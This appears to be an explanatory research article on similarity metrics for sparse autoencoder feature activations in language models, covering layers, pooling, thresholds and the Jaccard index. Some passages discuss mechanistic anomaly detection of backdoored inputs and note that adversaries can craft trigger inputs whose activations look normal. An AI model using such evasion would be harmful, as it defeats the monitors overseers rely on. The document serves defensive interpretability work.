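# Choosing a similarity metric for sparse autoencoder feature activations

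## Sparse autoencoder features and what a similarity score is asked to show

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to represent the internal state of a language model as a short list of active "features", each with a strength. Many features match something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or Arabic text. Each input produces its own list, so researchers can compute a similarity score for two inputs by comparing their lists. They use several formulas for this, which can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Which formula to use depends on what the lists contain and what researchers want the score to be evidence of.

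### From activations to features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called the activation vector, written x. Researchers often take this vector from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

Individual entries of x are hard to read, because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, start from a common explanation for this. Models, on this view, represent concepts as directions in the space of activation vectors, and they fit in more directions than the vector has entries by letting the directions overlap slightly. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder,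 which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The matrix W_enc has one row per feature. Multiplying it by x measures how strongly x points along each row, adding b_enc shifts the results, and the function σ turns most of them into zeros, giving the list of feature activations f(x). Each column of W_dec is the direction for one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, sums the results, and adds a constant vector b_dec to produce x̂, an approximation of x. Training reduces the distance between x̂ and x and, in one way or another, keeps the number of active features small.

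A feature is one entry of this learned dictionary, with a fixed direction and an activation of zero or more on each input. Some papers call it a "latent". Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reserve the word "concept" for the description a person would give. The distinction is useful because the SAE supplies only numbers. The label "Byzantine Empire" comes from a later step, in which a person or, more often, another language model examines the texts that activate a feature and guesses what they share.

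Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the largest had a dictionary of about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 of them were active on a given token, which is less than one in 100,000. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Comparing the features of two SAEs will miss any difference in the remaining variance, which can be up to 35%. The loss has practical consequences. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation on 113 text classification tasks in which classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the raw activations.

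### Which features fire

The function σ determines which features are on. Three versions are common, and each is applied to the pre-activation, the encoder's raw result for a feature.

ReLU keeps every positive pre-activation and sets the rest to zero. This alone leaves too many features active, so the training loss for ReLU SAEs usually includes a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty also pulls all activations toward zero, including those that should be large. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that when a concept is absent, its feature's pre-activation is low but not always negative, so ReLU keeps some weak false positives.

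TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. The researcher sets the number of active features directly and has no penalty to tune, but that number is then the same for every input. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) observe in *Beyond a Bag of Features* that a TopK SAE can therefore switch on a new feature only by switching off another, even when one input contains everything in another plus something more.

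JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold θ. A pre-activation above θ passes through unchanged, and anything lower becomes zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced JumpReLU for SAEs to separate two decisions that ReLU combines: whether a feature is on and how strong it is.

If four features have pre-activations of 5.0, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.8, ReLU leaves the first three active, TopK with k = 2 leaves the first two, and JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.5 for every feature leaves only the first. The number of active features differs even though the model's state is the same in all three cases.

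### Profiles, active sets and firing rates

An input's activation profile is the list of all its feature activations at a stated layer, either at a stated token position or pooled over several tokens by a stated method. Its active set contains the features that count as active under a stated rule. The simplest rule is that a feature is active if its activation is above zero. Bolik and colleagues use this rule and call the set a "signature". L0 is the average number of active features per token.

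Both profiles in a comparison have to come from the same SAE. Even when trained on the same model and data, two SAEs that start from different random values will number their features differently and learn partly different features. Whether two inputs share a feature therefore depends on the SAE as well as the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports an extreme case. In the middle layers of the models studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in activations lay along a single direction, and each training run produced a different set of features to reconstruct it. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal most harmed the model's predictions had no counterpart in a second run.

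Features also differ enormously in how often they fire. A feature's firing rate is the share of tokens, or of whole inputs, on which it is active in a large reference corpus. The token rate and the input rate are very different. For example, a feature that fires at random on 1% of tokens will fire at least once in nearly every 300-token text.

A dead feature never fires on the reference corpus. Using a sample of 10 million tokens, Templeton and colleagues found that roughly 2% of features were dead in their SAE with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. Gao and colleagues applied the same 10-million-token standard. Up to 90% of features died without countermeasures, but two changes to training reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE. Whether a feature counts as dead depends on the sample. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on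 synthetic data, includes features that met its definition of dead but still fired occasionally.

Dense features, at the other end, fire on a large share of tokens. There is no agreed cutoff. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, use a firing rate of 10% and give 10% to 50% as the usual range. Dense features are few. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that less than 0.06% of the features in SAEs with 131,000 entries, or fewer than 80 per SAE, fired on more than 10% of tokens. But because dense features fire so often, they make up a much larger share of any one profile than of the dictionary.

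Dense features reflect something in the model and are not just a flaw of training. Sun and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They removed the directions that the dense features covered from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, and almost no dense features appeared. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared again. Some dense features track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, some follow parts of speech, and some regulate how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is. Most of this information has little to do with what a text is about.

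An always-on feature is an extremely dense feature, active on practically every input. Almost any two inputs share it, so it can raise their similarity score without being evidence that they are alike.

### Why people compare profiles

Sometimes researchers use feature activations to study texts rather than the model. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) run documents through a model used only to read them, record each feature's highest activation in each document, and group documents whose active features overlap. They also compare how often features occur in two collections. Using this comparison on chatbot answers, they found that xAI's Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. These uses don't depend on how the reader model works internally, as long as the groups make sense to a person.

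Other researchers use similarity scores to study the model itself. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compares the features active on the same Serbian text in Cyrillic and Latin script, so that any difference comes from the script alone.

The safety use requires more of a similarity score than either of these. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats safety evaluation as an inference from a model's acceptable behavior on tested inputs to its behavior on the countless inputs nobody tested. The inference requires a large enough sample, test inputs that represent real use, and robustness that extends beyond the particular inputs tested. Profile comparison can be used to argue for the last condition. The argument is that if the same features are active on an untested input as on a tested one, the model is handling both in the same way and will behave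 alike on both.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give good reason not to assume that inputs of the same kind get the same processing. They took four simple tasks, such as addition, and wrote variants of each that differed in syntax, complexity or subject. For each variant they searched for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces the full model's behavior on that variant. They then tested each circuit on another variant of the same task. Both circuits worked on the other variant's inputs in only 43 of 136 pairs. Only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7.

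There is also evidence that shared processing helps predict behavior when someone can establish it. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, studied tasks such as judging whether an item's price lies between two bounds, then changed irrelevant details, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. They located the part of the activation vector that carries the key variable, moved it from a new input into the model's runs on verified inputs, and checked whether the answer stayed the same. Their best method improved the average AUC-ROC, a measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, by 13.84% over earlier methods. This result supports the second half of the safety argument more than the first, because Huang and colleagues intervened on the model to find out what the answer depended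 on, while a similarity score over two lists involves no intervention.

The same argument can be used in reverse, to find inputs that the model handles abnormally. A classifier may label a picture "airplane" because it shows an airplane or because someone trained the classifier to react to a hidden checkerboard pattern, and we can't tell which from the label alone. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore want to measure whether two inputs engage the same internal mechanisms. They avoid comparing activations because an adversary can craft inputs that trigger harmful behavior while the activations look normal. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried SAE features among many other signals. One of their scores counts the active features that never appeared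 on trusted inputs. Some detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

### Three senses of "alike"

Two inputs can be similar in that the same features are active on both. Metrics for this kind of similarity, most often the Jaccard index, measure how much the two sets of active features overlap. They ignore activation strength, so a barely active feature counts as much as the strongest one.

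Two sets of feature activations can also be alike because the same features are active at similar strengths. Metrics such as cosine similarity and weighted Jaccard use the activation values, so strong features dominate the score. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that responses of similar overall size need not involve the same features, so the match has to hold feature by feature.

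Similarity can also mean that the same features drive the output. Testing for this requires knowing each feature's effect, which is how much a chosen measure of the output changes when the researcher removes the feature or replaces its activation. These metrics weight features by that effect, or by a fast estimate of it called an attribution.

An active feature often has little effect on the model's answer. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features in two Gemma 2 models two scores. The input score measures how well a feature's associated words match the tokens that activate it, and the output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes those words. Few features scored high on both. An early-layer feature that activated on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. A late-layer feature had an input score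 of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write about hair. They measured the output score on one neutral prompt, so it shows what a feature can do. Its contribution on a particular input has to be measured separately.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for features from two different SAEs. Two such features can point in exactly the same direction without ever firing together, and their activations can be perfectly proportional even when their directions are unrelated.

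The safety argument depends on which features drive the output. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), current methods of this type identify which features are active, but the mechanisms that produce and use those features are in the network's parameters. Even if two inputs share a feature that drives the output, the network could therefore compute that feature differently for each.

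### A running example

The three senses can easily conflict for pairs of inputs as well. The profiles in this table are invented, and each firing rate is the share of inputs on which a feature fires.

| Feature | Firing rate | Input A | Input B | Input C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always on) | about 100% | 40 | 40 | 38 |
| 2 (dense) | 40% | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 1% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
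| 5 | 1% | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 1% | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 (dead) | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose A is a request for help making a poisonous gas from household cleaners, which the model refused during a safety test. B is a harmless question about the same cleaners, and C is a question about how to break into a neighbor's house. A and B share a topic, and features 3, 4 and 5 fire on both. Feature 6, which makes the model refuse, fires on both A and C. It does not fire on B, so something else causes the model's response to B.

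Feature 1 is more than five times as strong as any other feature in each profile, but it doesn't help distinguish the inputs. The profiles have six, six and five active features. These counts could come from a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE but not from a TopK SAE, which fixes the number.

A developer who has tested only question A and wants to know where the refusal will carry over needs a metric that puts A closer to C than to B. Someone sorting the three questions by subject needs a metric that puts A closer to B than to C.

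## Building the activation profiles to be compared

Before developers can choose a metric that rates A as more similar to C than to B, they need one activation profile for each question. A model with 62 layers produces 2,480 activation vectors for a 40-token question, one per token at every layer. To reduce these to a single profile, they have to choose a layer, choose or combine token positions, and decide which features count as active. All of these choices change the similarity scores, and some change which questions are rated most similar.

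Most of the tests below use the Jaccard index, which is the number of features active in both inputs divided by the number active in at least one. It runs from 0 for no shared features to 1 for identical active sets.

### Layer

Each layer normally has its own SAE, so both profiles have to come from the same layer. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* compares 300 sentences with altered versions at all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B. How overlap changed across layers depended on the alteration. For an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, overlap dipped in the first layer or two, peaked in the lower-middle layers and then declined. For the same sentence in Serbian and Russian, both written in Cyrillic, overlap stayed high in the early layers and fell through the second half. For two English wordings of one sentence, overlap was roughly flat, so the choice of layer matters less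 for that comparison.

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, saw a similar rise and fall in feature overlap across the layers of Gemma 2 2B. To detect requests outside a chatbot's intended subject, they first measured the overlap between pairs of texts from the same subject area, keeping only the k strongest features of each text. Average overlap was low in the early layers and peaked in the middle, and features were more input-specific in the late layers. The curve had this shape for every k they tried.

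The better layer is the one with the larger gap in overlap between related and unrelated pairs. High overlap alone is not enough, because unrelated texts may overlap more at that layer too. Shaheen and Mendelson note that they cannot tell from their curve whether the shared features are specific to the subject. Researchers should choose the layer using different pairs from the ones they report, because otherwise they are picking the most favorable of 62 results.

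The choice of layer may affect the scores more than the ranking of pairs. Bolik and colleagues ranked pairs by set overlap at different layers and found that the rankings often agreed strongly. For the Gemma models, agreement was typically higher with SAEs that had more active features per token.

### Token position and pooling

The last token is a common choice because it is the only position with access to the whole text. Each position can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The alternative is to pool, usually by taking each feature's maximum or average activation over all tokens.

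*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* tests max pooling, mean pooling, and the last token on Gemma-3-27B, using SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, Google's public collection for the Gemma 3 models. With max pooling, overlap rose to nearly 1.0. With mean pooling, overlap varied erratically from layer to layer, but the ranking of alterations stayed the same. Changing the script preserved the most overlap, followed by changing the wording, the language, and all three at once. Only the last token clearly separated related pairs from the baselines.

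Pooling feature activations raises overlap for an arithmetic reason. Suppose that every feature fires at random on 1% of tokens. The chance p that a given feature fires at least once in a text of n tokens is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For two unrelated texts, the feature is active in both with probability p² and in at least one with probability 2p − p², so the expected Jaccard index is about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

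If a profile records which features fired anywhere in a text, longer texts tend to look more alike. Suppose each feature fires independently on 1% of tokens. The expected Jaccard similarity between two unrelated texts of equal length is then about 0.005 for single tokens, 0.15 for 30 tokens and 0.91 for 300 tokens. Most real features fire on fewer than 1% of tokens, which weakens the effect, but longer texts will still tend to look more alike.

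Last-token profiles largely avoid the problem. In the same Gemma study, the Cyrillic version of a Serbian sentence averaged 5.4 more tokens than the Latin version. This difference explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two versions and was unrelated to the size of the active sets.

The order of pooling and encoding also matters. Researchers can encode every token and pool the feature activations, or pool the activation vectors and encode the result once. If they pool feature activations and count everything above zero as active, max and mean pooling give the same active set, because feature activations are never negative and a feature's mean is therefore above zero whenever its maximum is. The Gemma study got different results for the two, so it probably pooled the activation vectors first. An SAE trained on single tokens was not trained on pooled vectors, and a few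 tokens with very large activations can dominate a pooled vector. That could explain both the scores near 1.0 and the erratic ones.

Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, used max pooling successfully to group documents by their active features. They encoded each token at layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE of 65,536 features and compared every pair of documents by the Jaccard index. In one test, they used 1,000 written solutions to school math problems and kept only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". One resulting cluster contained solutions organized by words such as "First" and "Then", and another contained solutions that connected steps with "so" and "since". Given only the cluster descriptions, a language model assigned between 55% and 75% of the texts to their original clusters.

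Both findings can hold, because clustering needs only relative scores. If documents of one kind score 0.97 with each other and 0.94 with everything else, a clustering method can still separate them. A developer who wants to know whether a safety result carries over from one input to another needs more than relative scores, and 0.97 is hard to interpret when an unrelated pair scores 0.94. Keeping only 500 relevant features also removes much of what all documents share.

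Shaheen and Mendelson found pooling more stable than using only the last token. They averaged feature activations over tokens, removed features that fire very often in general text, and usually kept the ten strongest of the rest. This keeps the active set at ten features regardless of text length, so it cannot fill up with features that fired only once. Pooling may therefore be a problem mainly when researchers combine it with the above-zero rule.

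Profiles taken from the last token can make texts look more similar than they are. If two texts both end in a full stop, features that respond to punctuation or to the end of a sentence will be active in both profiles. The Gemma study did not test for this, but its unrelated pairs were also complete sentences and presumably ended the same way, so the gap between related and unrelated pairs is probably fair even if the scores are too high. The problem is worse with chat models, because the software usually adds the same formatting tokens to the end of every prompt. A simple check is to score unrelated texts that end in the same token, then change the ending of one and score them again.

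To study a particular word, researchers can build the profile from the feature activations at that word alone. Bolik and colleagues inserted words into the sentence "This is a ..." and used only the inserted word's token positions. If the word had several tokens, they counted a feature as active if it fired on any of them.

### Matching token by token

Researchers can also keep the tokens separate. For 30,000 snippets of up to 100 characters, Bolik and colleagues avoided combining all tokens into one set, because such a set can grow toward the size of the whole dictionary. They compared each token in one text with every token in the other and kept its best match. If S_u(t) is the active set of token t in text u, and u has T tokens, the score is

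$$M(u,v) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_{l}\,\bigl|S_u(t) \cap S_v(l)\bigr|$$

where l runs over the tokens of v. The score usually changes when u and v switch places, so they averaged the two directions. Suppose that u has two tokens whose best matches in v share 30 and 10 features, and v has three tokens whose best matches in u share 30, 10 and 5. The two directions give 20 and 15, and the final score is 17.5.

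This method shows which words produced the similarity. One cluster consisted of encyclopedia entries that list the meanings of a name, all containing the phrase "may refer to". The strongest matches were at the names, which were different in every entry, so the method had found more than a repeated phrase. However, Bolik and colleagues present only example clusters as evidence and did not test whether the method beats pooling.

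The score has practical drawbacks. It is a count, so its scale depends on how many features are active per token. The example clusters required an average of at least 25 shared features, which an SAE with 16 active features per token could never reach. Replacing the count with a Jaccard index for each pair of tokens would remove most of this dependence. Researchers should also leave out any opening words that the two texts share, because the model processes them identically and they will match perfectly. The number of token comparisons is the product of the two lengths, so two 300-token texts require 90,000.

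### The rule for "active"

Once there is a single profile per input, researchers can count every feature above zero, count only those above a higher cutoff, or keep the k strongest. They can apply the top-k rule to a profile from any type of SAE. In the running example, this choice is enough to reverse the answer:

| Rule | Jaccard index, A and B | Jaccard index, A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 5/7 = 0.71 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
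| Top 4 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Top 3 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/3 = 1.00 |

Features 1, 2 and 6 are the three strongest in both A and C, so the top-3 rule gives these inputs identical active sets. The above-zero rule also counts the weaker features about household cleaners, which A shares with B. A small k makes C the closer match to A only because the refusal feature is strong, and would exclude that feature if it were weak.

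A small k worked best for Shaheen and Mendelson. Their detector learns which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next, then flags texts that break the pattern. Its average AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell steadily from 0.928 with k = 10 to 0.908 with k = 128. They suggest that the additional features are mostly noise. The drop is small, and the detector doesn't use the Jaccard index, so this is only indirect evidence about similarity scores.

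In JumpReLU SAEs, a common cutoff above zero affects features unevenly because each feature already has its own threshold. At layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* reports thresholds from 201 to 5,198, with a median of 339. The median activation of an active feature was 518. A common cutoff of 518 would switch off half of the active features but would not affect features with higher thresholds. Setting each feature's cutoff to a multiple of its own threshold treats features more evenly.

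### Dictionary width and L0

A wider dictionary lowers the scores. When the Gemma study replaced its SAEs of 16,384 features with SAEs of about 262,000, overlap fell by a similar amount for every kind of alteration, and the ranking of the alterations stayed the same. The study attributes the fall to sparser activation in the wider dictionary. Another possible reason is that a wide dictionary can split one general feature into several specific ones, so two inputs that used to share the general feature may each activate a different specific one.

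The study's main SAEs had a low target L0 of 10 to 20 active features per token. SAEs with a higher L0 produced larger and noisier active sets but again preserved the order and the general shape across layers. The order also held in Llama-3.1-8B with different SAEs, but the scores were lower. The two script versions of a Serbian sentence had an average overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.73 in Gemma. A threshold chosen for one model and SAE can therefore be badly wrong for another.

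These tests cover the order of averages over 300 sentences. A developer comparing A with B and C would need to know that individual pairs stay in the same order, which the tests do not show.

L0 also sets how coarse the scores are. If two active sets of 15 features differ by one swapped feature, the Jaccard index is 14/16, or 0.88. With 100 features it is 99/101, or 0.98.

More active features can be an advantage. Bolik and colleagues clustered words by set overlap and compared the clusters with human categories such as birds. They used five Gemma 3 models and two dictionary widths, which gives ten comparisons between the highest available L0 range (60 to 150) and the lowest (10 to 20). At its best layer, the high-L0 SAE matched the human categories more closely in all ten. With the 4-billion-parameter model and the narrower dictionary, agreement was 0.47 for the high-L0 SAE and 0.37 for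 the low-L0 SAE, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the success of k = 10 in the detector, because lowering k removes the weakest features from a profile, while an SAE trained for a lower L0 has learned different features. The inputs also differed, with single words in one case and whole news texts in the other. The best setting for one task may not suit another, so researchers should test a few settings on pairs whose relationship they know.

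### How stable the active set is

A feature that is barely on for one input may be off for a nearly identical one. The risk depends on the feature's margin, which Li (2026) defines in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* as how far its pre-activation must move to switch the feature on or off. The margin is the distance from zero in a ReLU SAE and from the feature's own threshold in a JumpReLU SAE. In a TopK SAE, it is the distance from a cutoff set by the other features, so a feature can turn off even if its own pre-activation stays the same.

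Most active features in Gemma Scope 2's JumpReLU SAEs seem to be well above their thresholds. At layer 31, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* reports an average of 22.4 active features per text, with the median active feature at 1.67 times its threshold. About 11.6% of active features are within 10% of their thresholds, so raising every threshold by 10% would switch off two or three features in a typical text. These figures leave out features just below their thresholds, which a small change could switch on.

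They also do not show how far a change of wording moves the pre-activations. Bolik and colleagues added adjectives to nouns, as in changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel", and recorded the activation profile at the noun each time. Between 20% and 60% of the noun's active features typically switched off, and the share rose with each further adjective. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, up to about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer. About 80% of these now had a pre-activation close to zero at the noun, so they had faded rather than been strongly suppressed. A feature's absence at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model never used it.

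For TopK SAEs, Li tested how a change at one layer affects the next, using five public pairs of SAEs on small models from the Pythia family. Removing a single active feature at the earlier layer changed the active set at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, and reducing the feature's strength by 10% changed it in 19% to 25%. These percentages measure how often the set changed, not how much. A changed set may differ by just one feature, and swapping one feature out of 16 leaves the Jaccard index at 15/17, or 0.88.

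Li also tested one pair of ReLU SAEs. Removing a feature switched another feature on or off in 69% of cases, but the features that switched accounted for only 5% of the total change in activations, measured by squared size, compared with 73% to 84% in the TopK pairs. A ReLU feature starts from zero when it switches on, whereas a TopK feature jumps to about the level of the cutoff. Set overlap treats both events alike, but a metric that uses activation strength should be much less sensitive to the switching in a ReLU SAE.

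Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured directly whether TopK features survive a paraphrase. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary widths and three values of k, and grouped the features by firing rate. Rare features, with firing rates between 0.5% and 5%, became less reliable as k grew:

| k | Rare features still active after a paraphrase | Texts with a crowded cutoff |
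|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

The last column gives the share of texts in which the scores of the weakest selected feature and the strongest rejected one differed by less than 0.01. Survival barely changed with width, staying between 57.0% and 58.9% from 3,072 to 12,288 features. Features that fired at least half the time survived in 95.6% to 99.8% of cases. This is a problem for similarity scores because the features most likely to survive are the least useful for distinguishing inputs.

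At k = 128, Huang and colleagues also sorted the selected features into eight equal groups by their distance from the cutoff. Paraphrasing the text removed 94.1% of the features in the closest group, 0.6% in the farthest, and about half overall. Two sets of equal size that share a fraction r of their features have a Jaccard index of r/(2 − r), so losing half the features lowers the score for two texts with the same meaning to about 0.33.

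These numbers may not apply to last-token profiles, because Huang and colleagues averaged each text's activation vectors before encoding them. The numbers also vary by model and SAE. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba, rare features survived in 98.7% of cases in a narrow SAE with k = 32 and in 92.9% in a wide one with k = 128. When Huang and colleagues added a training term that rewards keeping a text's active features above the cutoff in its paraphrase, survival in GPT-2 rose from 46.7% to 55.5% on new texts.

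Developers can measure this instability in their own setup by scoring several paraphrases of question A against the original. If the paraphrases average only 0.5, developers can expect a score of at most about 0.5 between A and C, even if the model handles both questions the same way.

### Settings to report

A similarity score is hard to interpret or reproduce without the following details:

- the model, the SAE and its type, the dictionary width, and the L0 measured on the inputs in question (the Gemma study's 22.4 features per text was above its SAEs' target range of 10 to 20)
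- the layer, how the researchers chose it, and whether the result holds at other layers
- the token position, and whether the inputs end in the same token or share opening words or formatting
- the pooling method, whether it came before or after encoding, and the lengths of the texts
- the rule for "active", including any cutoff or k, and any features removed beforehand
- the scores of paraphrases and of unrelated pairs under the same settings

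## Comparing which features are active

The simplest way to compare two profiles is to ignore activation strength and count features. For any two inputs, let s be the number of features active on both, p the number active only on the first, q the number active only on the second, and z the number active on neither. Four common measures combine these counts:

$$\text{Jaccard index} = \frac{s}{s+p+q} \qquad\qquad \text{Dice score} = \frac{2s}{2s+p+q}$$

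$$\text{overlap coefficient} = \frac{s}{s+\min(p,q)} \qquad\qquad \text{simple matching} = \frac{s+z}{s+p+q+z}$$

All four measures range from 0 to 1. If we count every feature above zero as active, A and B in the running example have s = 5 and p = q = 1, while A and C have s = 3, p = 3 and q = 2. The last column of this table shows a small active set contained in a larger one, in a dictionary of 16,384 features.

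| Measure | A and B | A and C | 10 features inside a set of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 5/7 = 0.71 | 3/8 = 0.38 | 10/40 = 0.25 |
| Dice score | 10/12 = 0.83 | 6/11 = 0.55 | 20/50 = 0.40 |
| Overlap coefficient | 5/6 = 0.83 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| Simple matching | 8/10 = 0.80 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 0.998 |

Every measure puts A closer to B, so none of them suits the developer, who needs A to be closer to C.

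### Choosing among the four

The Jaccard index suits inputs with similar numbers of active features, when any difference between the two sets of features should count. Two sets cannot share more features than the smaller one contains, so the index can never exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. A score of 0.25 can therefore mean either that all 10 active features of one input are among the 40 of the other, or that two sets of 40 share only 16. Reporting the set sizes next to the score distinguishes these cases.

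The Dice score ranks pairs in the same order as the Jaccard index J, because it equals 2J/(1 + J). It is easier to interpret because, for two sets of equal size, it is the fraction of each set's features that are also in the other. The values are not interchangeable, since a Jaccard index of 0.50 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.67.

The overlap coefficient measures the share of the smaller set that is also in the larger one. This could suit comparing a short request with the same request inside a long prompt, but the coefficient ignores features that are only in the larger set. If the long prompt also activates role-play features that lead the model to comply, the score can still be 1.0. It is also unreliable for very small sets, because a set that contains only an always-on feature scores 1.0 against practically any other. It is safer to report two fractions, the share of the first input's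 features that are active on the second and the share of the second's that are active on the first. For the sets of 10 and 40 features, these are 1.0 and 0.25.

Simple matching counts features that are off on both inputs as agreement, so it is nearly useless for a whole dictionary. Two texts with 22 active features each and none in common still match on 16,340 of 16,384 features, a score of 0.997. Simple matching makes sense for a short list chosen in advance, such as 20 features related to harm and refusal, where the absence of a feature from both inputs is informative.

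In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tried all four measures and the phi coefficient, a correlation for on/off data, on a different problem, finding which features tend to fire together. They recorded which features of a Gemma 2 2B SAE fired in blocks of 256 tokens from 50,000 documents, grouped features that fired in the same blocks, and checked whether grouped features also pointed in similar directions. Phi gave the best match. This is not a reason to prefer phi for comparing inputs, because when nearly all features are off on both inputs, phi is close to s divided by the square root of the product of the two set sizes, which equals the Dice score when the sets are the same size.

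With a TopK SAE and single-token profiles, the choice between the Dice score, the overlap coefficient and the Jaccard index hardly matters. Both sets normally have k features, so if they share s features, the Dice score and the overlap coefficient both equal s/k, and the Jaccard index ranks pairs in the same order. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) uses s/k for codes with a fixed number of active units. It then subtracts the overlap with the most similar other class, because such codes overlap somewhat whatever they represent.

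Researchers also need a rule for comparing two empty sets, which can occur after they raise the cutoff or remove dense features. The Jaccard index is then 0/0. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) sets it to 1. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* treats an empty set of selected features as missing data. For a safety argument, treating the result as missing is better, because two empty sets are not evidence that the model handles the inputs alike.

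### The same sentence in another script or language

To interpret a Jaccard index, we need to know what values it takes for inputs whose relationship is clear. Serbian provides a good test because its speakers use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A fixed rule converts one into the other without changing the words, but the model receives completely different tokens for each.

For *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) wrote 30 sentence triplets in English and both Serbian scripts. Each triplet has an original sentence, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Karne ran them through five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, then used SAEs with 65,536 features to compare the sets of features active at the last token in three or four layers of each model.

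Karne's follow-up, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, uses 300 professionally translated sentences from news, educational and travel texts, and adds Russian. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked them, correcting 4% of the English ones and 29% of the Serbian ones. Each unrelated sentence was within three words of the original's length. The main results are averages over all layers of Gemma-3-27B, using SAEs with 16,384 features.

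| Pair of sentences | 30 triplets, five models | 300 sentences, one model |
|---|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence, two scripts | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Original and paraphrase, same language and script | 0.54 | 0.63 (English) |
| Serbian original and paraphrase, different scripts | 0.47 | |
| Same sentence in Serbian and Russian, both Cyrillic | | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | | 0.39 |
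| Unrelated Serbian sentences, different scripts | 0.28 | |
| Unrelated sentences in different languages | 0.19 (Serbian and English) | 0.13 (English and Russian) |

The columns differ in models, SAEs and sentences, so the useful comparisons are within each column. In both columns, changing the script preserved more of the active set than changing the wording did. The English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share no script, language or wording, yet they scored three times as high as unrelated sentences. At the best layer, the average was 0.57.

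If every text had 22 active features, an index of 0.13 would mean about 5 shared features, 0.39 about 12, and 0.73 about 19. Of the 12 features that the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase have in common, about 5 would probably be shared by any pair of sentences, so shared meaning accounts for roughly the other 7.

The 0.63 for English paraphrases is harder to interpret because the follow-up compares it with the maximum of 1.0, not with the score for unrelated English sentences. It is therefore unclear how much of the 0.63 comes merely from both texts being in English. The earlier study made this comparison within a single language and script, where paraphrases averaged 0.54 and unrelated sentences 0.28.

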